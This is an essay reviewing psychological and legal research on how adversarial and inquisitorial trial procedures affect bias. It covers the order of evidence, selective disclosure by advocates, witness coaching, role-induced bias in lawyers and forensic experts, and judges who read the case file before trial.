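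Spottswood has a different explanation. The judges heard a long list of isolated facts and answered immediately, so the last facts were the freshest in their memory. In one memory experiment, people who had just heard a list of words recalled over 90% of those at the end, about 65% of those at the beginning and 40% of those in the middle. When researchers inserted a distraction of ten or thirty seconds before the test, the advantage of the last words disappeared, but that of the first words remained. Jurors hear legal instructions and then deliberate, which takes much longer than thirty seconds, so the last facts they heard may have no such advantage by the time they decide.

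Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, challenged the recency finding, arguing that earlier experiments had not adequately simulated courtroom procedure. The new experiment followed the structure of a criminal trial, with opening statements, witnesses, cross-examination and a judge's summing-up before the verdict, and produced a primacy effect. The summing-up may explain this result, because it put a pause between the last evidence and the verdict, but the experiment differed from Walker's in several other ways. Spottswood relies heavily on Pennington's result to argue that primacy dominates in ordinary American trials, but acknowledges that nobody seems to have repeated the pause in another experiment.

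The effect of speaking order also depends on when people are asked for their judgments. In the order experiment, people rated the defendant's conduct repeatedly as the case went on, whereas courts tell jurors to wait until the end. José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson compared the two methods in 1998. With step-by-step ratings, the evidence heard last had more influence. With a single judgment at the end, the effect of order depended on what participants knew beforehand. Those who had received background information suggesting a motive gave more weight to evidence of innocence when it came last, while those without it gave such evidence more weight when it came first.

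Like the planted bias, the background information pointed towards guilt before the evidence began, but a late defence still worked best on the participants who received it. This suggests that an expectation of guilt formed before the hearing can be fairly easy to dislodge, though the evidence is weak because the experiment did not compare advocates with a neutral speaker.

Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect only when people judged the later evidence one piece at a time. Their case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons, and had four pieces of evidence on each side. Participants who rated every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The order made no significant difference among participants who gave one judgment after each side's whole set. In a second experiment,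 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set, and the corresponding averages, 61% and 55%, did not differ significantly.

This probably explains part of the large swing in Walker's experiment, but not the recency effect in the bias experiment, where the judges also gave one judgment per block. Those blocks were longer, though, with 25 facts read aloud instead of four on a screen, which would put more strain on memory.

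Recency effects have also appeared when participants gave no ratings before the verdict. In the second experiment by Engel and colleagues, participants who saw the exculpatory evidence last were the least likely to convict, those who saw the incriminating evidence last were the most likely, and those who saw a mixed order fell in between. Asking for a provisional verdict halfway did not change the size of the order effect. The researchers estimated that about 60% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence by the halfway point leaned towards conviction then, but only 33% convicted at the end. Among those who had seen only exculpatory evidence by then, 12% leaned towards conviction halfway and 58% convicted at the end.

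People can be expected to change their minds after hearing the other side, but these participants overshot, and the group most inclined to convict at the halfway point was the least inclined at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early theories become fixed. The same participants showed coherence shifts, and on Spottswood's reading, Carlson and Russo found recency in the same study that documented predecisional distortion. People can evidently interpret evidence in favour of the side that is ahead and still end up favouring the other side.

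Legal professionals show order effects too. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. One half of each summary pointed to guilt and the other to innocence. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half came last, by 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors, 0.08 among attorneys and 0.21 among lay people. The groups did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that legal training reduces the effect, though with 18 prosecutors the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The professionals read the summaries unsupervised, so nobody could check that they followed the intended order. A supervised repetition with psychology students found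 the same recency effect.

Wojciechowski and colleagues also found that giving a rating after the first half pushed the final rating further in the direction of the second half. Every judge in the 1972 bias experiment gave an opinion midway, which may have strengthened the recency effect there instead of anchoring the judges to their first impression. Engel and colleagues found no such effect from asking for a provisional verdict, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

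Thinking harder does not reliably remove the effect of speaking order either. Saul Kassin and colleagues showed mock jurors an ambiguous interrogation video between a prosecution argument and a defence argument. Jurors who enjoyed solving problems were more influenced by the first argument, while those who preferred not to think more than necessary were more influenced by the last. The jurors who enjoyed solving problems may have used the first argument to interpret the video. A court that selected only thoughtful jurors might therefore favour the side that spoke first instead of the side that spoke last.

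### Choosing who speaks last

Two advocates can't both have the last word, so an adversarial procedure needs a rule for who gets it. In American federal trials, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence replies, and the prosecution answers. German law gives the defendant the last word, and lets the defence lawyer speak again if the prosecution responds to the lawyer's closing speech. Engel and colleagues favour the German rule because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so any advantage from speaking order should go to the defendant. However, their experiments varied the order of the evidence, not the order of closing speeches. The effect of a final speech alone could be much smaller after a long trial in which everyone has already heard the evidence.

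The last speaker may also have an advantage that does not depend on the judge's memory or bias. *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) analyses a mathematical model in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call any of them. In the model, a litigant may prefer to go second but never prefers to go first. Whoever goes second can choose evidence after seeing what the other side has presented.

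A fixed speaking order could undo some of the good that separate advocates do. If a judge expects guilt and the defence speaks last, recency works against the bias. If the prosecution speaks last, the two add up. The same rule would have the opposite effect on a judge who leaned towards acquittal, and a court usually doesn't know which kind of judge it has. Choosing the order by lot would be fair on average, but a defendant has only one trial. (A language model could judge the same debate in both orders. A human judge can't unhear the first one.)

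A neutral presenter can mix the two sides' facts so that neither side gets the whole second half. The 1972 experiment could not show this advantage because it presented the facts in two blocks. In the experiments by Engel and colleagues, mixing the evidence led to verdicts between those of the two one-sided orders.

Courts could also keep the advocates but stop having each side present its whole case in one block. Spottswood proposes that a neutral person open the trial by stating what is in dispute and draw up an even-handed order of witnesses, with strongly partisan testimony after more neutral testimony. The lawyers would still examine and cross-examine. The judge or jury would learn from the opening statement that there are two versions before either side had argued for one, which is what Fuller wanted opposed advocates to achieve. Spottswood worries that lawyers would fight over the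 ordering and drive up costs, or that the neutral person would favour one side. Spottswood suggests trying the procedure in a few federal district courts first.

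## How advocates change the evidence before it reaches the judge

The judges in the 1972 experiment heard the same fifty facts no matter who read them out. Outside the laboratory, advocates choose which evidence to look for and which to leave out, and they talk to witnesses before the court does. A judge who resisted every early leaning could still reach the wrong verdict because the evidence was already unbalanced when it was presented.

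In 1973, Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested a claim that came partly from Freedman, who had written in 1970 that the relevant facts are most likely to come out if each side has its own partisan investigator.

### Buying facts

Lind and colleagues asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of Adams, Zemp and the piece of glass. The students came two at a time and worked in separate cubicles. They investigated by buying facts from the experimenter, with five chances to buy as many as they liked. They paid in points, which they believed would partly determine their earnings. Each fact cost more than the last, much as remote evidence takes a lawyer more effort to get. Each student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

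Half the students were client-centred advocates. The experimenters told them to advance one man's interests and tied part of their pay to a favourable verdict. The other half were court-centred. Their job was to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student also heard which kind of opponent they faced. Finally, the experimenters controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured the student's side. (Court-centred students had no side, so the experimenters had to define one for them.)

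When only 25% of the facts were favourable, client-centred students bought an average of 26 facts and court-centred students about 20, a significant difference. When 50% or 75% were favourable, the difference was not significant. Lind and colleagues suggested that a court-centred advocate stops looking once confident about what happened, while a client-centred advocate stops once there seems to be enough evidence to win. Freedman's claim therefore did not hold as a general rule, but the results fit a narrower version, that partisans search harder when they are losing.

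The students differed far more in which facts they passed on. Lind and colleagues measured this with an index that is 0 when an advocate passes on the same mix of favourable and unfavourable facts as they found, and 1 when they pass on only favourable facts. Across conditions, court-centred students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15, and client-centred students between 0.81 and 0.97. If 25% of the facts a student found were favourable, an index of 0.95 means that about 96% of the facts they passed on were favourable.

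Oddly, client-centred students held back less when they believed their opponent was client-centred too. Their index averaged about 0.85 against client-centred opponents and 0.95 against court-centred ones. Lind and colleagues thought that a partisan opponent made students keener to win, which led them to misread some damaging facts as helpful. This fits their finding that students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them tended to pass on more unfavourable facts (a correlation of −0.60 between the estimate and the index).

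Diamond and Zeisel offered another explanation, that an advocate who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to reveal it first, when it does less harm. For this reason, criminal defence lawyers often ask their own clients about a criminal record before the prosecutor can. Asking the students to mark each fact as helpful or harmful would have distinguished between the two explanations, because only a student who had misread a fact would have marked it wrongly.

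### What each pair gave the judge

A judge hears from both advocates, so their combined presentation matters more than either one's alone. The experimenters matched the students into 52 pairs afterwards, because some students had been told of an opponent who wasn't there. The table shows what the pairs found and passed on. For the mixed pairs, the first number is the share of facts favouring the client-centred advocate's side.

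| Pair | Split found | Split presented | Distinct facts presented | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two client-centred | 50–50 | about 50–50 | 18.8 | 5 |
| Two client-centred | 25–75 | about 36–64 | 18.1 | 8 |
| Two court-centred | 50–50 | about 50–50 | 19.8 | 5 |
| Two court-centred | 25–75 | about 25–75 | 19.9 | 8 |
| One of each | 50–50 | 60–40 | 20.3 | 10 |
| One of each | 25–75 | about 33–67 | 20.3 | 8 |
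| One of each | 75–25 | 88–12 | 19.3 | 8 |

No arrangement reliably gave the judge more distinct facts than another. If anything, the opposed pairs gave slightly fewer. Advocates in these pairs bought many facts but left out most of those that hurt their own side, and their opponents did not always supply the missing ones.

The mixed pairs favoured the side with the client-centred advocate, even when that side was already far ahead. Lind and colleagues compared this arrangement with German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer works for the client and the prosecutor is less partisan than an American one. They thought the arrangement might suit a society that wants defendants to have a constant advantage.

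Opposed pairs did not change an even split but shifted an uneven one towards the weaker side, which the researchers had not expected. The students' purchases account for nearly all of this shift. In the fully adversarial condition, students with 25% favourable facts bought 27.5 on average, of which about 7 were favourable. Students with 75% favourable facts bought 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each student passed on only the favourable facts, the judge would get 7 for one man and 13 for the other, a split of 35–65.

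About half of the weaker side's gain came from the stronger side stopping its search early, although Lind and colleagues credited the weaker side's hard work. If both students had bought 22 facts, the split would have stayed at 25–75. Raising only the weaker side's purchases to 27.5 moves it to 29–71, and cutting only the stronger side's to 17 moves it to 30–70. The stronger side's effect is less certain, because client-centred students with strong cases did not buy significantly fewer facts than court-centred students did.

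Each row has five to ten pairs, so all these splits are rough. The opponents were also matched only on paper, so nobody could answer the other side's evidence or go back for more facts after hearing it. A real opponent might use those opportunities to expose what the other side left out.

### When the tilt helps

Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the tilt towards the weaker side. The facts that lawyers find may not represent all the evidence, a mismatch they called sampling error. Court-centred advocates pass an unrepresentative sample on to the judge unchanged. Opposed advocates partly correct it, but they make the same adjustment when the sample is accurate, so the judge does not see the full strength of the better case.

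Suppose the lawyers have found a 25–75 split. The next table shows how far each presentation is from the truth, in percentage points, for three possible states of the full evidence.

| Share of all evidence favouring the weaker side | Court-centred pair presents 25% | Opposed pair presents 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points too low | 14 points too low |
| 25% | exact | 11 points too high |
| 10% | 15 points too high | 26 points too high |

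In the last row, the sample already made the weaker side look stronger than it was, and the advocates made it look stronger still. The opposed pair comes closer to the truth only if the real share is above 30.5%, halfway between 25% and 36%.

A sample this misleading is rare if chance is the only cause. Someone who draws 20 facts at random from a large, evenly balanced pool will find five or fewer in favour of a given side about 2% of the time. How much correction makes sense therefore depends on how common lopsided cases are. Moving from 25% to 36% amounts to adding sixteen imaginary facts, evenly split, to the twenty real ones:

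(5 + 8) / (20 + 16) = 13/36 = 36%.

This correction is about right under a standard statistical model (a beta distribution centred on an even split) if the true shares have a standard deviation of 12 points, which puts roughly two cases in three between 38% and 62%. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the best correction adds only three imaginary facts and moves the 25% to about 28%. Cases that go to trial may be closer to the first situation than disputes in general are, because the parties have more reason to settle a lopsided dispute.

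Real samples can also mislead for reasons other than chance. If the police stop looking for other explanations once they have a suspect, their evidence will favour guilt however much of it they collect. A defence lawyer who keeps searching can then help more than the random-sample arithmetic suggests.

This benefit is probably larger in real cases than in the experiment, because the experimenters fixed the percentage of favourable facts. A student who started with 25% kept getting 25%. In a real case, a lawyer who was merely unlucky at first should get better results by continuing, while one whose client is in the wrong should keep finding mostly unfavourable facts. If a lawyer investigates ten more facts, about five will be favourable when the full evidence is evenly balanced, but only two or three when it is split 25–75 against the client. The extra searching would help the unlucky side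 more than the side that deserves to lose.

A judge who knows that both sides hide their bad facts might also try to allow for it, though whether judges can is a separate question.

### Lawyers with more than one case

The benefit depends on the weaker side's lawyer working harder. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would, because each student had only one case, whereas a busy public defender has many and may respond to an unpromising one by seeking a plea bargain and turning to a case with better prospects. They attributed this mismatch to the experiment's design, not to the use of a laboratory, and suggested giving each student a series of cases.

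To illustrate their objection, suppose a defender has ten spare hours and two clients. Each hour of work raises the chance of acquittal by five percentage points in a close case and by one point in a nearly hopeless one. A defender who wants as many acquittals as possible will spend the time on the close case. The client with the weaker evidence then gets less investigation, which reverses the pattern Lind and colleagues found.

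Recent data from Texas give the objection some support. Michael Braun, Ronald Wright and Jenia Turner used digital records to study whether defence lawyers in four counties opened the evidence prosecutors sent them in felony cases between 2018 and 2020. A substantial number never opened it, according to the abstract reproduced by Lewis (2025) in *Lawfare*. The rate varied with the county, the seriousness of the charge and the lawyer's experience, among other things.

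This shows that some advocates don't even read the evidence they get for free, let alone pay for more. It doesn't show that lawyers drop their weak cases in particular, because a lawyer who never opens the file can hardly know from it how weak the case is.

### Witnesses who have met a lawyer

The students in the 1973 experiment could withhold a fact but not reword it. Lawyers can also influence how witnesses describe the facts. For example, a lawyer who spoke to Damaska's pedestrian before the trial might have changed how she told her story.

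Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this in two studies, with 52 witnesses in the first and 51 in the second. Psychology students played the witnesses and the lawyers. The witnesses watched a fight on film. A different lawyer then interviewed each witness, either as an advocate for one of the parties or in a nonadversarial role. A week after seeing the fight, the witnesses testified about it.

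In both studies, witnesses interviewed by an adversarial lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. However, the result depended heavily on the lawyer's Machiavellianism, or readiness to manipulate other people. This trait showed in how aggressively the lawyer conducted the interview. Adversarial lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

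The witness's slanted testimony passed the influence of the lawyer's role on to adjudicators who were new to the case and had never met the lawyer. It affected both their impression of the facts and their judgment of who was responsible.

Two opposing lawyers may not cancel out each other's influence. If one is pushy and the other is mild, or if only one reaches the key witness early, the testimony as a whole will favor one side. The balance of the evidence would then depend partly on the lawyers' personalities, which have nothing to do with who started the fight.

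Sheppard and Vidmar thought their results were probably conservative, because trained lawyers should be more persuasive in an interview than psychology students. They also acknowledged that real procedures may contain safeguards against slanted testimony. Cross-examination is an obvious safeguard, and a real witness may worry about perjury. Each study had about fifty lawyers, divided by role and then by personality, so the individual groups must have been small. The finding about Machiavellian lawyers is therefore less secure than the overall slant, which appeared twice.

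A witness might also lean towards one side without any coaching, just from being "a witness for the defence". Vidmar and Laird studied the witness's role in 1983, and *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) cites their work among demonstrations that social roles can strongly affect behaviour. A ban on rehearsing testimony, like the one on the European continent, would deal with the lawyer's influence but not with the witness's sense of belonging to a side. To remove that as well, the court would have to call the witnesses itself.

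### Advocates who come to believe their side

Lawyers, like AI debaters, often argue for a side that someone else chose. Experiments suggest that advocates find it hard to keep an accurate private view of the case. Such a view would let them make informed decisions about what to disclose and when to settle.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports on a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, 391 students held a mock Supreme Court argument about two fund managers accused of insider trading. One student argued for the government, one argued against it and one played a justice, with roles assigned essentially at random. Afterwards the students predicted who would win in the real Supreme Court. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who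 had argued against it and 40% of the justices.

Most of the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier, but the gap was about the same in the one semester when students had known their roles for five days. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 percentage points is compatible with 70% of the students having no bias.

In the last two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among those who saw it and 31 points among students who received their roles in class and didn't see it. The 26-point figure has a margin of error of plus or minus 26 points, so the reminder could have helped quite a lot or not at all. The students also argued before they predicted, while a practising lawyer usually has to advise the client before going to court.

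Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in Engel and Glöckner's first experiment. In it, 149 students in Bonn read the case of the employee and the company safe as interns for either the prosecution or the defence. They spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side, then estimated how a real court had decided the case. They earned five euros for a correct answer and had nothing more to gain by favouring their side. The share who predicted a conviction was 14 percentage points higher among the prosecution's interns than among the defence's. A larger reward in a second experiment did not remove the bias either.

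Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, ran ten experiments with 3,104 people. Giving people an incentive to advocate was enough to change their beliefs about guilt, character and punishment. This happened among practising lawyers too, so professional training doesn't seem to prevent it.

These beliefs can affect what the judge hears. Engel and Glöckner found that their participants reached a one-sided view mainly by playing down the evidence against it. A prosecutor who has to disclose evidence that helps the defence must first recognise it as helpful, and one who sincerely thinks that an alibi witness is worthless may see nothing to disclose. But a biased reading can also lead advocates to disclose more. If Lind and colleagues were right about their client-centred students, some of those students revealed damaging facts because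 they had convinced themselves that the facts helped their side.

Advocates misjudge each other as well. In two experiments reported in *The Adversarial Mindset* (2020), Simon, Ahn and colleagues assigned people to adversarial roles. People saw the case in a way that suited their own side and assumed that their opponent's view was distorted in the opposite direction. According to an account from Temple Law School, participants read the same ambiguous facts about an alleged theft by an employee, as an advocate for the employee, an advocate for the employer or a neutral adviser. The neutral advisers' ratings fell between those of the two advocates, and each advocate overestimated how unfavourably the other saw their case.

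Participants were considerably less biased when asked how a neutral authority would see the case, so they seem to have known that their own view was partisan. But Engel and Glöckner's students were also estimating what a neutral authority had decided, with money at stake, and their roles still influenced their answers.

*Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, a 2023 study by Jeklic with 166 participants, found that legal advisers' bias resisted attempts to remove it. Some stronger measures worked better in Jeklic's study the next year. Law students read a civil dispute believing that they represented one side, and learned only later that they represented the other. According to the abstract in Lewis, this eliminated the bias in how they rated the arguments and reduced it in their estimates of the award. Threatening advocates with dismissal for a wrong estimate suppressed both biases. Asking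 them to produce and assess arguments for both sides reduced the bias in the ratings but not in the estimates.

A law firm could in principle copy the first of these measures by having a colleague read each new file before learning which side the firm was on. But the lawyer who argued the case would still be partisan and choose which evidence to pass on to the judge.

### Experts on a side

Expert witnesses, unlike advocates, are supposed to be impartial, so a psychologist who assesses whether an offender is dangerous should reach the same score whoever pays. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk scales, and deceived them about who wanted the scores.

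According to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, the researchers offered experienced practitioners a free two-day workshop on the scales in exchange for agreeing to do paid work for a state agency, which was supposedly reviewing many files on sexually violent offenders. When the practitioners came back weeks later, they all received the same four files, but half met a real lawyer who appeared to work for the prosecution and half met one who appeared to work for the defence.

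Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution-side expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of defence-side experts did. Experts usually give very similar scores on these scales, so a difference this large is hard to explain as ordinary disagreement, though not every expert was biased.

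Studies of real cases had already found partisan patterns in experts' opinions. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these studies cannot explain the patterns because they are not true experiments. A prosecutor who wants a high score may hire an expert known for giving high scores. Murrie's experiment ruled this out because the researchers decided which side each expert worked for. In a real trial, lawyers could choose favorable experts and those experts could also shift toward the side that hired them, which would put the two experts further apart than either process alone.

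Later experiments have been less consistent. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two research groups that used the same letters from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer to try to influence mock experts. One group found the bias and the other did not.

Their own online experiment also had a mixed result. They gave an ambiguous child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess whether a witness's account was credible. Each participant worked for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and rated the account's credibility from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 20 among those working for the defence and 27 among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, but ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. The groups did differ in which evidence they named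 as most important, with those working for the defence putting more weight on evidence against the account. Half the participants had to compare the possible explanations in a grid, a method intelligence analysts use, but this made no significant difference.

The letters and phone calls participants received also differed in content. The defence and the alleged victim's lawyer each stressed their own side's evidence, while the court covered both sides. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore have come from this emphasis rather than from loyalty to whoever hired them. On average, participants working for the defence found the case significantly easier to assess than those working for the court, even though everyone had the same file.

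## The questioning judge whom the experiments left out

The student judges in the 1972 experiment could not ask a question, test a fact or send for another witness. Damaska thought this spoiled the comparison, because a continental trial depends on a judge who does these things.

### Silent judges and settled facts

In Damaska's manslaughter example, witnesses can tell the court how fast the car was going, but the court has to infer what the driver knew or intended. It must also decide whether such driving fell below the legal standard of care, an evaluation no witness can make for it. Damaska held that courts hear evidence to establish facts, so an experiment on the presentation of evidence should give the judge facts to establish.

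The judges in 1972 heard fifty statements, and the experimenters apparently expected them to accept every one as true. The judges only had to decide whether the defendant's use of force was lawful given those facts and, under the subjective standard, infer what the defendant had believed. In Damaska's view, the researchers had studied how people react to the results of an inquiry that someone else had finished.

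Both versions of the experiment had silent judges and facts already sorted by side, which are features of the adversarial trial. Using two readers instead of one only made the division between the two sets of facts clearer. Damaska therefore restated the finding more narrowly: in a close case, two people summarizing established facts counteract a judge's expectation of guilt better than one person does.

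The closeness of the case worried Damaska too. If the experimenters had told the judges to acquit unless guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, even the biased judges might have given similar verdicts whether they heard one presenter or two. With 25 facts on each side, that instruction would push nearly everyone towards acquittal. This is a conjecture, but a new experiment could test it by adding one sentence to the judges' instructions.

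Leaving out the questioning judge could have made the advocates' advantage in the 1972 experiment larger or smaller than it would be in a realistic comparison. A judge who can ask questions may clear up a confusion when it matters, or bring out something that neither side wants mentioned, whereas cross-examination can make an honest witness look unreliable. The experiment gave the inquisitorial side none of these advantages, but it also spared that side the weakness Fuller feared most, the early theory a judge needs to run an inquiry.

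Peter Brett's critique, *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973), appeared a year after the experiment. Brett pointed out that an inquisitorial judge is free to look for more evidence. That freedom is another thing missing from the design, since the student judges had fifty facts and could not look for more.

### Too different or too similar

Damaska thought the two versions in the bias experiment were too similar, whereas Diamond and Zeisel thought the researchers had made the two systems too different. Both criticisms can be right, because Diamond and Zeisel were reviewing all of Thibaut and Walker's book. They objected to an inquisitorial judge who learns about the case only by questioning the parties and alone decides when there are enough facts. They called such extremes "parodies of the real world", since continental lawyers take part too.

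An experimenter who compares only the extremes also cannot tell whether something in between works better. Diamond and Zeisel suspected it might. They pointed out that the more assertive American judges already keep firm control of their trials and sometimes question witnesses at crucial points.

Thibaut and Walker did run one experiment with an active judge. They kept the adversarial form and had the judge behave either very actively or very passively, expecting participants to feel they had less control when the judge was active. Participants thought the procedure was equally just either way. But the study was about perceived fairness, so it did not show whether a prior leaning sways an active judge more easily. Planting a bias in the active judge and recording the verdicts would have brought the programme much closer to Fuller's question.

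Diamond and Zeisel's doubts about student participants also began with the fairness studies. They wondered whether college-educated people might be less willing than others to hand a decision to a third party, and then extended the doubt to the rest of the book. Later work by Pauline Houlden, who had taken part in many of the programme's experiments, gave them some support. She asked psychology undergraduates and prisoners in a Florida county detention centre about plea bargaining, and the two groups' answers differed in several ways. Students' views therefore may not match defendants', but the study offers little evidence on whether students and professional judges respond differently to a planted bias.

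### Does a simulation have to resemble a court?

Damaska reports that Thibaut, Walker and Lind recognized the importance of an active judge in the inquisitorial model, but thought their simulation represented "considerable movement" towards the pure types, especially on the nonadversarial side. They were partly right, because a speaker who belongs to neither party resembles an official inquiry more than two partisans do. But the simulation came closer to a court only in how information reached the judge, whose own role was the same in both versions.

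Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson published a longer critique in *Law and Human Behavior* in 1979. In the same volume, Lind and Walker gave a more ambitious defence than the one about movement towards pure types. As Anderson and Hayden describe it in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice* (1980), an experimenter starts with a general theory, derives a prediction and builds a situation that contains the theory's variables. The situation doesn't have to look like a courtroom, because the experiment tests the theory, and people then apply the theory, not the experiment, to real courts. If the theory holds only for some kinds of dispute, further tests will show which ones.

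Anderson and Hayden replied that researchers can find a theory's limit only by testing beyond it. If adversarial procedure works as the theory predicts in injury disputes but not in contract disputes, researchers who use only injury cases will keep confirming the theory without discovering its limit. Similarly, if having two advocates reduces bias in a judge who only listens but not much in one who asks questions, repeating the 1972 procedure would not reveal the difference, because it had no questioning judge.

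They also accused the programme of inconsistency, because its researchers said that critics could not fault a simulation for being unlike the real world, yet drew real-world recommendations from it. Diamond and Zeisel list some of these recommendations. Thibaut and Walker thought their findings supported adversarial hearings in disputes over federal disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions, and they criticized procedural rules that gave judges more control over the parties.

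Anderson and Hayden were commenting on Houlden's plea-bargaining study, which had ended with a recommendation to let defendants attend the bargaining session and speak when they thought it would help. They asked for three kinds of resemblance, or "verisimilitude", before anyone draws such a conclusion:

- Structural: the simulation should match the form of the real institution. In some courts no bargaining session exists, because the lawyers simply apply the going rate for the offence.
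- Sociological: it should allow for who uses the institution and what they know. In a field study of pre-trial conferences in Florida, only 19% of the defendants who attended made more than five comments, compared with 88% of the police.
- Conceptual: the researcher's idea of the problem should make sense to someone who knows the law. A defendant who bargains wants a good deal, and a true account of the crime may be no help in getting one.

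Damaska's objections to the bias experiment are mostly structural or conceptual. The structural fault is that the judge is silent, and the conceptual fault is that the experiment treats evaluating settled facts as presenting evidence.

Houlden (1981), in *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions*, rejected the criticism. The paper argues that Anderson and Hayden misunderstood Lind and Walker's account of when research needs to replicate reality, misconceived what a theory is, and misrepresented the plea-bargaining study. It also argues that their distinction between three kinds of verisimilitude was unnecessary and that they could not support it.

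Lind and Walker were right that an artificial experiment can still test a theory. A psychologist can test whether people discount partisan speakers without using a real courtroom. But Lind and Walker's defence works only if the experiment includes the variables in the theory. Fuller's theory includes the task of directing the inquiry, which the 1972 judges didn't have, so the experiment tested only the part of his theory about opposed advocates.

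Damaska's argument doesn't undermine the finding about two opposed speakers, because it offers no other explanation for it. The finding could matter wherever someone decides by listening to summaries, as when an official reports on an investigation to a disciplinary board. But it can't settle whether American or German trials control bias better, because the experiments included neither the German judge's questions nor the American lawyers' cross-examination.

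### Judges who read the file first

English and American lawyers readily treat a judge's prior knowledge of a case as a bias in itself. Damaska contrasted this with the continental view, in which a judge who has read the file is like a scientist who holds a tentative theory and can still give it up. Continental lawyers were puzzled, for example, by the screening of jurors for the trial of Jack Ruby, whom millions had seen on television shooting Lee Harvey Oswald. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how easily judges give up their tentative theories.

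The German legal scholar Bernd Schunemann and his colleagues at the University of Mannheim investigated this with files and trial transcripts. *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes* (Barton, 1993), a lecture to defence lawyers on when to introduce evidence, describes three of the experiments and the theory behind them. In Germany a court reads the file before trial and opens the main proceedings only if it thinks a conviction sufficiently likely. Schunemann argued that a judge who has made this assessment starts the trial with a hypothesis of guilt. When a witness then clears the defendant, the testimony conflicts with that hypothesis. The judge can resolve the conflict by deciding that the witness is unreliable or that the other witnesses are enough to convict, or by giving up the hypothesis. Giving it up takes the most mental adjustment, so Schunemann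 expected judges to do so only when the favourable evidence was exceptionally strong. Psychologists call this tendency to undervalue evidence against an early hypothesis the inertia effect.

In one experiment, 45 participants acting as judges read either an incriminating file or one with evidence for and against guilt, and said whether they would open the trial. All then read the same transcript, which left the defendant's guilt uncertain. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and were more confident in their decisions. Both groups had read a file, so the difference shows the influence of the file's contents rather than of reading a file at all. Saying that they would open the trial may also have committed some participants to a view, and the design can't separate the two effects.

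In another experiment, 35 judges and prosecutors read a long trial transcript on a computer. Some had received the full investigation file a few days earlier, and they convicted significantly more often than the others. If the groups were about equal in size and the verdicts were simply guilty or not guilty, the gap must have been roughly 30 percentage points or more to reach statistical significance, and it probably overestimates the true effect.

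A higher conviction rate doesn't prove distortion, because someone who has read a file full of incriminating evidence and then a mixed transcript has seen more evidence of guilt than someone who has read only the transcript. The participants' memories are better evidence of distortion. Late in the trial a witness spoke in the defendant's favour, and the file readers remembered this testimony less accurately and attributed statements to the witness that the witness had never made. Extra evidence of guilt would not justify those errors. But the file readers also had much more material to keep apart, so some of their mistakes could be ordinary confusion.

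Some German handbooks for defence lawyers recommended holding back a favourable witness for surprise, and a further experiment tested this tactic. Thirty-four legal trainees read the file and a transcript, which for some of them ended with a surprise witness who accused the prosecution's witnesses of lying and plotting against the defendant. Of those who read the surprise testimony, 80% convicted, compared with 68% of the others.

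Barton calls this a boomerang effect, in which evidence for the defence strengthens the prosecution's case. The verdicts are poor evidence of that, because the percentages fit 12 convictions out of 15 and 13 out of 19. If the extra witness had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 36% of the time. The experiment gives better evidence about credibility, because those who read the surprise testimony rated the main prosecution witnesses as significantly more believable. They may have been defending an early theory, as Schunemann would predict, or they may have found a last-minute story about a plot far-fetched and concluded that the defence had nothing better to offer. Since everyone had read the file, the experiment can't show that the file was responsible.

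Barton found the experiments persuasive on the whole but saw several limits to them. The effect depended on an uncertain case with unreliable evidence, and in some of the experiments the witnesses were prison inmates. Barton doubted that the effect would be as strong where forensic evidence was clear, or when judges were choosing a sentence. On German court panels, the lay judges and some of the professional judges don't read the file, so those who have read it are usually in the minority.

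People who have read nothing can still form an early view at the hearing, and a continental judge has some control over what they hear first. Barton describes the trial of two young adults who had robbed an elderly couple and locked them in a cellar, where the couple suffered for days because the rescue the robbers expected never came. The presiding judge called the elderly man immediately after the reading of the charge, and the court did not hear the defendants' account until days later. The two lay judges were pensioners. The defendants received sentences of nearly ten years. Barton blames the order of the evidence, but nobody knows what the court would have done with a different order.

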